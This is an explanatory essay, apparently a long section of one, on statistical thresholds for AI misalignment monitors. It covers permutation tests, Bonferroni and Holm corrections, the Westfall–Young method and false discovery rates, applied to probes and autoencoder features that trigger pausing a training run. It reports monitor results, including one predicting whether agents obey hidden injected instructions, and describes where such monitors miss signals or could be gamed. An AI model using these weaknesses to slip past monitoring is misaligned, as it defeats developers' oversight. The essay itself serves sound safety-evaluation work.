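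The number of different shuffles can also limit how small the p-value gets. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that the shuffles all differ from each other and from the original arrangement. Suppose the developer wrote the 1,000 prompts from ten templates, five for audit prompts and five for benign ones. Prompts from one template resemble each other, so the developer has to move each template's prompts as a block. There are only 252 ways to divide ten templates into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, however long the computer runs.

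Using random networks would take too much compute. Each new network has to be run on the prompts, and testing features also requires training a new autoencoder for each network. Korznikov and colleagues report that training each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one high-end processor. At that rate, training 655,359 autoencoders on a single processor would take about 900 years.

### Prompts are cheap and training runs are not

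Shuffling prompts measures how much a feature's average would vary if the developer had picked other prompts for the same model. The developer also needs to know how much the average would vary if they had trained the model again from a different random start, which shuffling can't measure. Two sound models will differ somewhat on almost every feature, and with enough prompts the developer can detect those differences with great confidence.

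Suppose that a feature's average varies between sound runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, measured in units of its spread across single prompts. The standard error from 500 prompts is 1/√500, or about 0.045. If the developer compares a new run with the true average over sound runs but allows only for the choice of prompts, the z-scores will have a standard deviation of

√(1 + 0.1² × 500) = √6 ≈ 2.45

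instead of 1. About 2% of features in a perfectly sound model will then score above 5, which is roughly 680 flags at one checkpoint. Collecting more prompts makes this worse. With 5,000 prompts, about 24% of the features would exceed 5, because the test has become sensitive enough to notice the harmless differences between runs.

To allow for this variation, the developer needs several sound runs, and each run counts as a single observation no matter how many prompts it processes. The simplest test ranks the new run among *n* sound ones. If the new run is also sound, and all of them came from the same process, it has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring highest. That is the smallest p-value the test can give, so reaching 5% takes 19 sound runs. A developer that completes six a year would need more than three years to collect them, and would almost certainly change how it trains models in that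 time.

Nineteen training runs are enough for one score, such as a single probe chosen beforehand or one number that summarises all the features. Testing 32,768 features separately requires 655,359 runs, by the same calculation as before.

The developer could get by with fewer runs by assuming that a feature's average follows a bell curve across them. With ten sound runs, they can estimate the mean and standard deviation of that curve. But the standard deviation is itself uncertain with so few runs, so the new run must score about 10.7 estimated standard deviations above the mean to reach the p-value that 32,768 features require. If the developer knew the curve exactly, 4.7 would do. Ten runs also can't show whether the bell curve holds anywhere near that far out. (Features bring an extra complication, since autoencoders trained on different models don't produce matching lists of features.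 The developer would have to apply one autoencoder to every run, which is only reasonable if the runs start from the same pretrained model.)

### A threshold with a guarantee

The rank test guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate only on average over all the sets of 19 runs the developer might have had. If the developer's set happened to score unusually low, the false-alarm rate at its threshold would be far above 5%. Gao asks for the stronger guarantee of 95% confidence that the threshold in use has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

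Take *m* harmless alarm units, such as tasks the agent completed safely, and set the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false-alarm rate of this threshold is the share of all harmless units that would score above it. This share can exceed α only if every one of the *m* units happened to miss the top α of the distribution. If the units are independent, the probability of that is (1 − α)^*m*. To be wrong with a probability of at most δ, the developer needs

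(1 − α)^*m* ≤ δ, which means *m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 independent harmless units. The minimum is 29 for a 10% false-alarm rate and 2,995 for a 0.1% rate. With 19 units, the developer could be only 62% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

With more units than the minimum, the developer can set the threshold at the second or third highest score and catch more real cases. Gao's procedure sets no threshold when there are fewer units than the minimum.

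The hypothetical developer can easily collect 59 units if each unit is a task, but would need almost ten years to collect 59 sound training runs.

### Four monitors

Gao applied this procedure to monitors in four settings. People usually summarise such monitors by their AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the monitors that used activations alone:

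| What the monitor predicts | Harmless units for calibration | AUROC | Caught at the 5% threshold | Caught at the 10% threshold | Actual false alarms at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes (Models Under Pressure) | 69 | 0.945 | 50% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Whether the model will refuse (LASR) | 372 | 0.934 | 72% | 78% | 8.7% |
| Whether an agent will obey hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
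| Whether an agent will fail a web task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The first monitor ranks a bad case above a harmless one almost 95% of the time, but it misses half the bad cases at the 5% threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many alarms to be usable. In one exploratory test, Gao trained the refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%. The most extreme example is a secondary AgentDojo monitor that averaged activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.92 when scored attempt by attempt, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

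AgentDojo also shows how the guarantee can fail. The 100 calibration cases gave 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 8.9%, within the 10% limit. The monitor then raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that so many would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, and concludes that they didn't. The test used different user tasks from the calibration, which may partly explain the difference. AgentDojo had two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance, which makes the detection rates less reliable but doesn't affect the count of false alarms.

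This is a serious warning for the developer, because its calibration data will always come from before the event that matters. The formula for 59 units is valid only if new units resemble old ones, and adding more old units won't make that true.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless units, fewer than the 29 required for a 10% threshold, so the procedure set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, and a careless report could describe this as a false-alarm rate of zero. A developer who has promised to act on a detector should therefore say beforehand what happens if the calibration data can't support a threshold. Otherwise the developer could avoid having to act by collecting too little data.

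### Extending the tail with a curve

When running hundreds of thousands of shuffles would take too much computation, statisticians often run about a thousand and extrapolate. They fit a smooth curve to the largest shuffled scores and extend it to the real score. They usually use the generalised Pareto distribution, because it has been proved to approximate the far tail of a very wide range of distributions.

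Suppose *k* of the *B* shuffled scores lie above some high level, and the real score lies above it by an amount *y*. The estimated p-value is then

(*k*/*B*) × (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail in which extreme scores are fairly common. At ξ = 0 the second factor becomes *e*^(−*y*/σ), and a negative ξ means that the tail stops completely at a finite score.

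In a genetics application, *eQTLMAPT*, the method gave p-values down to 10⁻⁸ from 1,000 shuffles. That many shuffles alone could not have given a p-value below about 10⁻³, so the last five orders of magnitude come entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

Small errors in the shape ξ then have large effects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shuffled scores lie above the level and the real score lies 12σ above it. With 100 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so if the true value is 0, an estimate of −0.1 or 0.1 would be unremarkable.

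| Estimated ξ | Estimated p-value | Below 0.0000015? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.000038 | No |

The table keeps σ fixed, whereas a real fit would adjust it a little to compensate. Still, the same feature could easily set off the trigger or fall short by a factor of 25, depending on the random shuffles used.

The zero in the first row is a new form of the false certainty that Phipson and Smyth warned about. A negative ξ makes the curve end at 10σ, which gives a score of 12σ a probability of zero. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by forcing the curve to end beyond the real score. The resulting p-values are always positive, and they were accurate in simulations with two standard statistical tests. But the p-value of an extreme score now depends partly on how far beyond it the curve has to extend. Peschel and colleagues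 set that margin with a formula, choosing constants that worked well in a range of settings. Nobody has shown that those constants would work for features that are zero on most prompts and occasionally very large.

Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016), in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, compared several such shortcuts. All of them had the right error rates on average and similar power, but fitting the tail was more likely to give a different decision from the reference analysis on a given test. Winkler and colleagues still recommend it for most purposes. That is sensible for a brain map with thousands of points, where a few changed points hardly alter the picture, but a changed decision matters much more when a single feature can set off a trigger. Gao doesn't fit tails and uses only scores that actually occurred.

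A developer can reasonably use a fitted tail to decide which features to examine first. Before pausing a run because of a fitted tail, the developer should run the full set of shuffles for the flagged feature, which takes very little computing once the scores are stored. This check isn't possible when the observations are training runs, because the developer can't produce another half a million of them.

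## Limiting the chance of even one false trigger

A developer who has promised to pause a training run after any single flag needs to limit the family-wise error rate (FWER), the chance of even one false positive. Given valid p-values, a stricter threshold for each test is enough to do this, but it is hard to find one that doesn't also miss most real signals.

### Bonferroni and Šidák

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate α equally among the *m* tests and flags a detector only if its p-value is at most α/*m*. With α at 5%, the threshold at a checkpoint is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each of the hypothetical developer's 20 probes and about 0.0000015 for each of the 32,768 features.

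Dudoit, Shaffer and Boldrick (2003), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Microarray Experiments*, give a short proof that this works. Suppose the null hypothesis holds for *m*₀ of the *m* tests. Each of these has a probability of at most α/*m* of producing a false flag, and the probability that at least one of them does is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So

FWER ≤ *m*₀ × α/*m* ≤ α

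The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent. It also works whichever null hypotheses are true, a property statisticians call strong control. Weak control limits false positives only when every null hypothesis is true. That would be little use to the developer, because training changes some features for harmless reasons, and once one feature has really changed, weak control no longer covers the others.

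The Šidák correction replaces α/*m* with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*), which makes the FWER exactly α when the tests are independent and every null hypothesis holds. The choice between the two thresholds hardly matters. For the 32,768 features, Šidák lowers the required z-score only from 4.667 to 4.662. If the tests tend not to fire together, the FWER under Šidák can exceed α, but with α at 5% it can't exceed 5.13%.

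### Holm's method and closed testing

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni by relaxing the threshold after each flag:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*m*. If it is larger, stop and flag nothing.
3. Otherwise flag that detector and compare the next p-value with α/(*m* − 1), the one after with α/(*m* − 2), and so on.
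4. Stop at the first p-value that fails.

Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. None of its thresholds is stricter than α/*m*, so any p-value that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm.

Holm's method keeps the FWER at most α. By the Bonferroni proof, the *m*₀ tests whose null hypotheses hold all have p-values above α/*m*₀ with probability at least 1 − α. In that case, when Holm's method reaches the first of these tests, it has flagged at most *m* − *m*₀ others. At least *m*₀ p-values remain, so the threshold is at most α/*m*₀. The test's p-value is above this threshold, so the procedure stops without rejecting any true null hypothesis.

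In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four have a true shift of 6 standard errors, two have a shift of 3, and four have none. Bonferroni has a 44% chance of flagging both shifts of 3, and Holm's method has a 57% chance.

However, Holm's method makes no difference to a trigger that goes off at any single flag. Its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, so if the smallest p-value is above that threshold, neither method flags anything. Once the trigger has gone off, Holm's method can help investigators find what else has changed, but it adds little when there are thousands of features. After 100 flags among 32,768 features, the threshold has risen by only 0.3%.

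Holm's method is a special case of closed testing. Suppose the developer has three probes, A, B and C. To flag A, they must reject four hypotheses, each with a 5% test: that A has no signal, that A and B both have none, that A and C both have none, and that all three have none. This works because one of the combinations consists of exactly the probes without a signal. The developer can't flag any of those probes without rejecting that combination, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. As Hommel (1988) explains, using Bonferroni for every combination gives Holm's method. Other tests of the combinations give other methods, some more powerful. But 20 probes already have 1,048,575 combinations, so closed testing is only practical for features if there is a shortcut like Holm's.

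### How many real signals the correction misses

The table gives the Bonferroni thresholds for a 5% FWER in one-sided tests.

| Family | Tests | Threshold (z) | Chance of catching a true shift of 4 | True shift caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe chosen beforehand | 1 | 1.64 | 99% | 2.49 |
| 20 probes, one checkpoint | 20 | 2.81 | 88% | 3.65 |
| 20 probes, 40 checkpoints | 800 | 3.84 | 57% | 4.68 |
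| 32,768 features, one checkpoint | 32,768 | 4.67 | 25% | 5.51 |
| 32,768 features, 40 checkpoints | 1,310,720 | 5.38 | 8% | 6.22 |

The detection rates are for a single checkpoint. A signal that persists could also be detected at later checkpoints, though testing those adds little to the chance of detection if the developer reuses the same prompts.

Testing 40 times as many features raises the threshold by only 0.71, but the developer then catches a shift of 4 a third as often, because so few of its scores reach the new threshold. Using more prompts can make up for this, because a shift's z-score grows with the square root of the number of prompts. With about 1,200 prompts instead of 500, a shift of 4 becomes one of 6.2, which the developer would catch about 80% of the time even with 1,310,720 tests. More prompts also make harmless differences between sound training runs easier to detect,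 so adding prompts only helps if the reference allows for those differences.

### Keeping only the largest shuffled score

Bonferroni treats every feature as a separate chance of a false positive, even if many of them move together. The statisticians Westfall and Young devised a permutation method that avoids this. Applied to the stored scores from 500 audit and 500 benign prompts at one checkpoint, it works as follows:

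1. Compute a z-score for each detector from the difference between its averages on the two sets.
2. Shuffle the labels "audit" and "benign" among the 1,000 prompts, keeping all the detectors' scores for a given prompt together.
3. Recompute every z-score and write down only the largest.
4. Repeat the shuffle until there are, say, 999 of these maxima.
5. Take the 95th percentile of the maxima as the threshold, and flag every detector whose real z-score exceeds it.

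More exactly, the developer can flag a score if (b + 1)/(n + 1) is at most 0.05, where n is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles whose maximum is at least as high as the score. This is the rule in *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016). With 999 shuffles, b can be up to 49.

The method controls the FWER because at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest score among the detectors without a signal exceeds the threshold. The shuffles show how large that maximum tends to be by chance. Each shuffle keeps a prompt's scores together, so features that rise and fall together in the real data also do so in the shuffled data. In the earlier example, where the features come in groups of eight perfect copies, the threshold would be about 4.21 instead of 4.67. The developer would catch a true shift of 4 about 42% of the time instead of 25%,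 without having to estimate any correlations.

About a thousand shuffles are enough because the developer is estimating the 95th percentile of the maxima, and about 50 of 999 maxima lie beyond it. Separate p-values would need 655,359 shuffles. The FWER at the resulting threshold will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%. If the developer splits the 5% evenly over 40 checkpoints, each gets 0.125%, and the same relative precision requires 39,999 shuffles.

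In *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) compared the method with an ideal one that knows the true dependence between tests. They proved that its threshold approaches the ideal one as the number of tests grows, if real signals are rare and the tests fall into many small blocks that are independent of each other. In their simulations, with 100 to 10,000 strongly correlated tests and ten real signals, the method found 20% to 250% more of the signals than Holm's. The developer's features may be less correlated, which would make the gain smaller. A threshold close to 4.67 would mean that the features behave almost independently.

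### When shuffling is fair

Like the permutation test for a single feature, the method requires the labels to be interchangeable if no detector has a signal, a condition called exchangeability. Dudoit and colleagues point out that shuffling tests whether the two groups have the same distribution, but the researcher may only care whether the averages are the same. A feature whose scores have the same average in both groups but vary more on audit prompts could be flagged for the wrong reason.

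Systematic differences between the two sets of prompts also break the assumption. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016) describes a remedy for characteristics that take only a few values, which is to shuffle only within groups that share a value. If most audit prompts are about programming and most benign ones are casual conversation, the developer would shuffle programming prompts and conversations separately. If the reference is an earlier checkpoint run on the same prompts, the developer should instead randomly swap the "old" and "new" labels within each prompt. The paper says there is no standard solution for differences that don't divide neatly into groups.

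Strong control also requires that a real signal in some features doesn't change the distribution of the other features' scores. Meinshausen and colleagues show that this condition holds when each test uses only the labels and its own detector's scores.

The choice of score affects which features the method can find. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies a test of this kind to autoencoder features, using the raw difference between averages. It avoids z-scores because, in its data, dividing by the estimated spread gave larger scores under random labels than under real ones. A test on raw differences is also valid, but the features with the most variable activations will supply most of the maxima, and a feature with less variable activations may never reach the threshold.

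Another version converts each feature's score to its own p-value before picking the most extreme, so that all features are compared on the same scale. Dudoit and colleagues warn that this version is more sensitive to the number of shuffles. With 32,768 features and 1,000 shuffles, about 33 features will reach their highest score in any given shuffle. Nearly every shuffle will then contain the smallest possible p-value, so a real result can't have a smaller one. The developer would again need hundreds of thousands of shuffles.

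This version works well when there are only a few dozen tests. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* uses it to correct for the different ways a researcher could have analysed the same data. A developer with 48 defensible forms of one deception test could run all 48 under every shuffle and compare the smallest p-value from the real data with the smallest from each shuffle. The forms use the same prompts and mostly agree, so this should lose much less power than dividing 5% by 48. The developer does have to list the forms in advance.

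### Giving trusted probes more of the budget

Bonferroni's proof requires only that the separate error rates add up to at most 5%, so they don't have to be equal. If the developer puts the 20 probes and 32,768 features into one family and gives every test the same error rate, the probes together get 0.06% of the total allowed error rate, even though each probe is meant to detect a property that matters. The developer can give the probes a larger share.

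| Split of the 5% at one checkpoint | Probe threshold | Feature threshold | Probe shift of 4 caught | Feature shift of 4 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every test | 4.67 | 4.67 | 25% | 25% |
| 2.5% to probes, 2.5% to features | 3.02 | 4.81 | 84% | 21% |
| 4% to probes, 1% to features | 2.88 | 4.99 | 87% | 16% |

Giving the probes half of the budget more than triples their chance of catching a shift of 4 and lowers the features' detection rate by only four percentage points. Giving the probes more than half adds little, so an even split between the two kinds of detector is a sensible default.

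The developer must fix the split before seeing any scores. If they move budget towards whichever detector looks interesting, the error rates no longer add up to 5%. The guarantee holds even if the probes are poor. If a probe only detects words associated with dishonesty, giving it more budget wastes power but doesn't increase false positives due to chance. A developer who would rather not pause could therefore give most of the budget to probes that have never reacted to anything, so a reviewer should ask what evidence supports each large share.

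### Looking for many weak signals at once

A global test checks whether the scores as a whole are consistent with chance. Its null hypothesis is that no detector has a signal. The test can reject that hypothesis when many features shift slightly, even if none of them is convincing by itself.

The Simes test sorts the p-values and rejects this null hypothesis if the *j*th smallest is at most *j*α/*m* for any *j*. With 32,768 features, one p-value below 0.0000015 would be enough to reject it. So would 100 p-values below 0.00015, a threshold that about five would meet by chance. The test's false positive rate is exactly α for independent continuous p-values and at most α under some kinds of positive dependence, but Dudoit and colleagues note that this limit doesn't hold for every kind.

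Fisher's method adds the logarithms of all the p-values. If the tests are independent and no detector has a signal, −2 Σ ln *p* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom, and an unusually large value is evidence of a signal somewhere. The method relies heavily on independence. If the features came in groups of eight copies, a nominal 5% test would give a false positive about 28% of the time.

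Higher criticism counts how many tests pass a threshold and compares this with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague observes that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed the score

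HC = √*m* × (*F* − *a*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*))

where *F* is the fraction of tests with a p-value below *a*. Donoho and Jin take the highest value of this score over a range of *a*, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance how common or strong the signals are. They proved that, with very many independent tests, this detects a small fraction of real signals whenever the best possible test could.

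Suppose that 1,000 of the developer's 32,768 features each shift by 1 standard error. Bonferroni would flag at least one of them only 12% of the time. But about 881 of all the features would score above 2, compared with about 745 if none had shifted. If the features are independent, that excess is 5 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin's theory suggests that Bonferroni is about as good as higher criticism when there are no more than *m*^(1/4) real signals, which is about 13 here. The theory describes the limit of infinitely many tests, so this is only a rough guide.

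Correlation weakens this kind of evidence too. If the features came in groups of eight copies, the excess would be only 1.8 standard deviations. The developer can allow for correlation by recomputing the global score under each shuffle and using the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold, as Westfall and Young do with the maximum.

Calibration is a more serious problem. If the true standard deviation of the z-scores is 1.05 instead of 1, a model with no real signals will have about 931 features above 2, a higher count than the 1,000 real signals produced. A slight difference in topic between the audit and benign prompts could have a similar effect. I would be reluctant to let a global test pause a run by itself, however small its p-value.

 

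A global test also can't identify which feature differs from the reference, so a developer who has only a global result knows that something differs but not what to investigate or retest. One critic of multiple-comparison corrections compared them to telling a doctor who has ordered 20 laboratory tests that some results are abnormal, without saying which. Frane replies that this describes a single global test, not Bonferroni, which tests each hypothesis separately.

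### Testing groups before their members

Testing features in groups is a compromise. Suppose the developer sorts the 32,768 features into 256 groups of 128 similar features before the run. They test each group at a level of 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. The null hypothesis is that no feature in the group has a signal. They then test individual features only in the groups where they reject that hypothesis, dividing each group's 0.0002 among its 128 features.

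Each group's chance of a false trigger stays at or below 0.0002, even though the group test and the tests of its members together are each allowed that error rate. In a group with no signals, the developer can't flag a member without first flagging the group, which has a probability of at most 0.0002. In a group with a real signal, flagging the group is correct, so only the tests of its members can go wrong, and their error rates add up to 0.0002. Over 256 groups the total is at most 5%. Goeman and Solari (2012), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, prove more generally that, under a simple condition, each step of a sequential method only has to control errors when all earlier rejections were correct.

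The gain depends on how the developer tests the groups. One option is to add up a group's 128 z-scores and divide by √128. If 30 of those features each shift by 2 and the features are independent, the group has a 96% chance of passing its threshold of 3.55. Testing the features separately would flag at least one of the 30 only 11% of the time. But a single feature with a shift of 4 adds only 0.35 to the group's score, so the developer would almost certainly never test it individually.

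The Simes test avoids this loss, because any feature that passes the ordinary Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000015 also makes its group pass. However, it has less power than the sum against 30 weak signals. Since a misalignment signal could plausibly appear as one strong feature or many weak ones, the developer could split the group's budget equally between the two tests.

### The case against adjusting

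Some researchers reject all of these corrections. According to *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020), the clearest objection is *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), by Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*.

Rothman points out that a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis whether a researcher runs one test or a billion. More comparisons produce more mistakes only because there are more statements that could be wrong. Adjusting for multiple comparisons reduces these mistakes but misses more real associations. Rothman thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because adjusting treats chance as the default explanation for whatever researchers observe, while empirical science assumes that nature follows regular laws. He argues that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

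The point about individual tests is correct, but the developer has promised to stop the run if any detector is flagged. Testing the 32,768 features at the 5% level would produce about 1,638 false flags at every checkpoint. An unadjusted trigger would therefore stop every run, whatever the model was like, and a stop would not be evidence of misalignment.

Using the correction does not require believing that chance explains everything, because strong control limits the chance of any false trigger even when some signals are real. Frane also argues this against Rothman. The case in which no detector has a real signal still matters in practice, since that is when a pause would be least justified.

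Rothman's argument about missed signals is stronger. An epidemiologist who follows a false lead loses some time, about as much as a developer who spends an afternoon examining a flagged feature. A rule more lenient than the threshold for a pause, such as one based on the false discovery rate, is better suited to deciding what to examine. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, treat the dispute as one about hypothesis testing. A developer can publish every detector's score without adjusting any of them, but needs a correction when a rule bases an action on the highest score.

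### Multilevel models

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object instead that an effect is rarely exactly zero. They therefore worry less about wrongly rejecting that hypothesis than about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. They recommend a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's spread. The model then pulls each estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the estimates are noisy or the true effects seem similar.

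If σ is the standard error of each estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, comparing two estimates in this way multiplies the ordinary z-score by

1 / √(1 + σ²/τ²)

When the true effects hardly vary, τ is small and the z-scores shrink towards zero. When they vary a lot, the z-scores barely change.

Gelman and colleagues compared ordinary tests with a multilevel model on simulated data based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found a significant difference in 5% of them, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. It used no extra information about the schools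 and no explicit correction for multiple comparisons.

Their scepticism about exact zeros fits sound training runs fairly well, since these differ from one another in harmless ways. If those differences give the z-scores a standard deviation of 2.45, as in the earlier example, that will be clear from the spread of the 32,768 scores. A multilevel model would use that spread and treat a score of 5 as only about twice the typical size, whereas a Bonferroni correction that assumes a standard deviation of 1 would flag it.

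The amount of shrinkage depends on the assumed distribution of true shifts. Suppose nearly all the features have tiny true shifts, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a standard error, and one has a real signal with a z-score of 10. A bell-curve model multiplies every score by about 0.1, which reduces the real signal to 1. A distribution that allows for rare large shifts would avoid this, but the developer then has to specify how rare and how large, with few or no confirmed examples of misalignment to go by. Gelman and colleagues developed their method for social science and programme evaluation, where the estimates usually measure the same phenomenon in different places. They accept that true zeros can make sense in genetics, and that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" when the null hypothesis is approximately true. The eight schools are more like twenty probes for deception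 than like 32,768 assorted features.

A developer who uses a multilevel model also needs a threshold for pausing, and outsiders will want to know how often a sound AI model would cross it. The estimate depends on modelling choices that the developer made and may have an interest in. However, the developer can replace the z-score in Westfall and Young's method with the multilevel model's adjusted score for each feature, refitting the model under every shuffle and keeping the largest score. If the labels are exchangeable, using the 95th percentile of those largest scores as the threshold limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when no feature has a signal, even if the assumed distribution is wrong. A bad assumption would still make real signals harder to detect.

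## Screening thousands of features with a false discovery rate

A developer who only needs a list of features to investigate can control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the flags. If a procedure flags *R* tests and *V* of them are false positives, then

FDR = E[*V* / max(*R*, 1)]

where E means the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. The maximum in the denominator means that an empty list counts as free of errors.

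Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed this rate because controlling the chance of even one false positive greatly reduces power and often isn't necessary. For example, in a trial that compares two treatments on many outcomes, one mistaken outcome needn't overturn the conclusion that the new treatment is better. They also considered screening, such as when chemists test many compounds and follow up the promising ones. A few false leads do little harm there, but too many would burden the follow-up.

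### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

To keep the FDR at or below a level *q*, the developer follows three steps:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*th smallest with *i* × *q*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *i* that passes, and flag that test and every test above it in the list.

Suppose ten probes give the p-values below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold at 5% | Holm threshold at 5% | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at 10% |
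|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.10 |
| Flags | | 2 | 2 | 6 |

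Part of the difference arises because the family-wise error rate was set at 5% and the false discovery rate at 10%, which are typical choices. At 10%, Bonferroni would flag three probes and Holm's method would flag four.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that meets its threshold, and flags it and every p-value ranked before it, even those that miss their own thresholds. Holm's method stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. If all ten p-values were 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag all ten, and Holm's method would flag none.

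The thresholds come from estimating the share of flags that are false. With a cutoff of *a*, chance produces at most *m* × *a* flags on average, so if *r* tests pass, a cautious estimate of that share is *m* × *a*/*r*. A cutoff of 0.04 flags six probes, for an estimate of 10 × 0.04/6, or 6.7%. Raising the cutoff to 0.09 adds a seventh probe but increases the estimate to 12.9%, which is over the limit. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure flags as many tests as possible while keeping this estimate at or below *q*. For independent tests, they prove that the true FDR is at most *q* × *m*₀/*m*, where *m*₀ is the number of true null hypotheses.

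The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure helps most when there are many real signals. Suppose that 100 of the hypothetical developer's 32,768 features each shift by 4 standard errors and the features are independent. At one checkpoint, Bonferroni at 5% detects about 25 of these shifts. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% lowers the threshold to about 3.5 standard errors and detects about 69, along with eight false positives. If only one feature shifts by 4 standard errors, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% detects it about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for Bonferroni at 5%.

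### Correlated features

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the same procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher score on a feature without a signal must never make high scores on other features less likely. For one-sided tests on jointly normal scores, this condition holds if no feature without a signal is negatively correlated with any other feature.

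Autoencoder features probably break this condition. The training penalty encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time, so when one feature accounts for something in the text, a similar feature may stay at zero. For arbitrary dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide *q* by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*

For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so the thresholds become 0.0034, 0.0068, 0.0102 and so on. The procedure then flags four of the ten probes, because the fourth p-value of 0.012 is below its threshold of 0.0137 and no later p-value is below its own. For 32,768 features the sum is 10.97, so the developer has to run the ordinary procedure at 0.91% to get a 10% FDR. In the example with 100 real shifts, the developer would catch about 41 instead of 69.

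This is often more cautious than the data require. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) observe that with dependent p-values the ordinary procedure usually keeps the FDR below its nominal level. They worry more about how much the share of flags that are false varies around its average. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* shows how extreme this variation can be, using about 610,000 simulated and real datasets of DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA). Some of these datasets were correlated and had only true null hypotheses. For those, the procedure correctly reported nothing in more than 95% of cases, but in the rest it sometimes flagged as many as 20% of all the measured sites.

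For the developer, 20% would be about 6,500 features. A reviewer who saw that many flags from a procedure with a 5% FDR would reasonably conclude that the model had changed, but chance can also produce a list that long. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of a change unless the developer has shuffled the labels to check how often this happens.

### The odds for a single flag

Reviewers usually want to know about individual features rather than the whole list. A feature's q-value is the lowest FDR level at which the procedure would flag it. In the table, the sixth probe has a q-value of 6.7% and the seventh 12.9%. Some versions of the procedure estimate *m*₀/*m* from the data, which gives lower q-values when many null hypotheses are false.

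A q-value of 6.7% doesn't mean that the sixth probe has a 6.7% chance of being a false positive. The figure describes the whole list down to that probe, and the strong results at the top make the average look better. The local false discovery rate describes results with one particular score *z*:

local FDR(*z*) = π₀ × *f*₀(*z*) / *f*(*z*)

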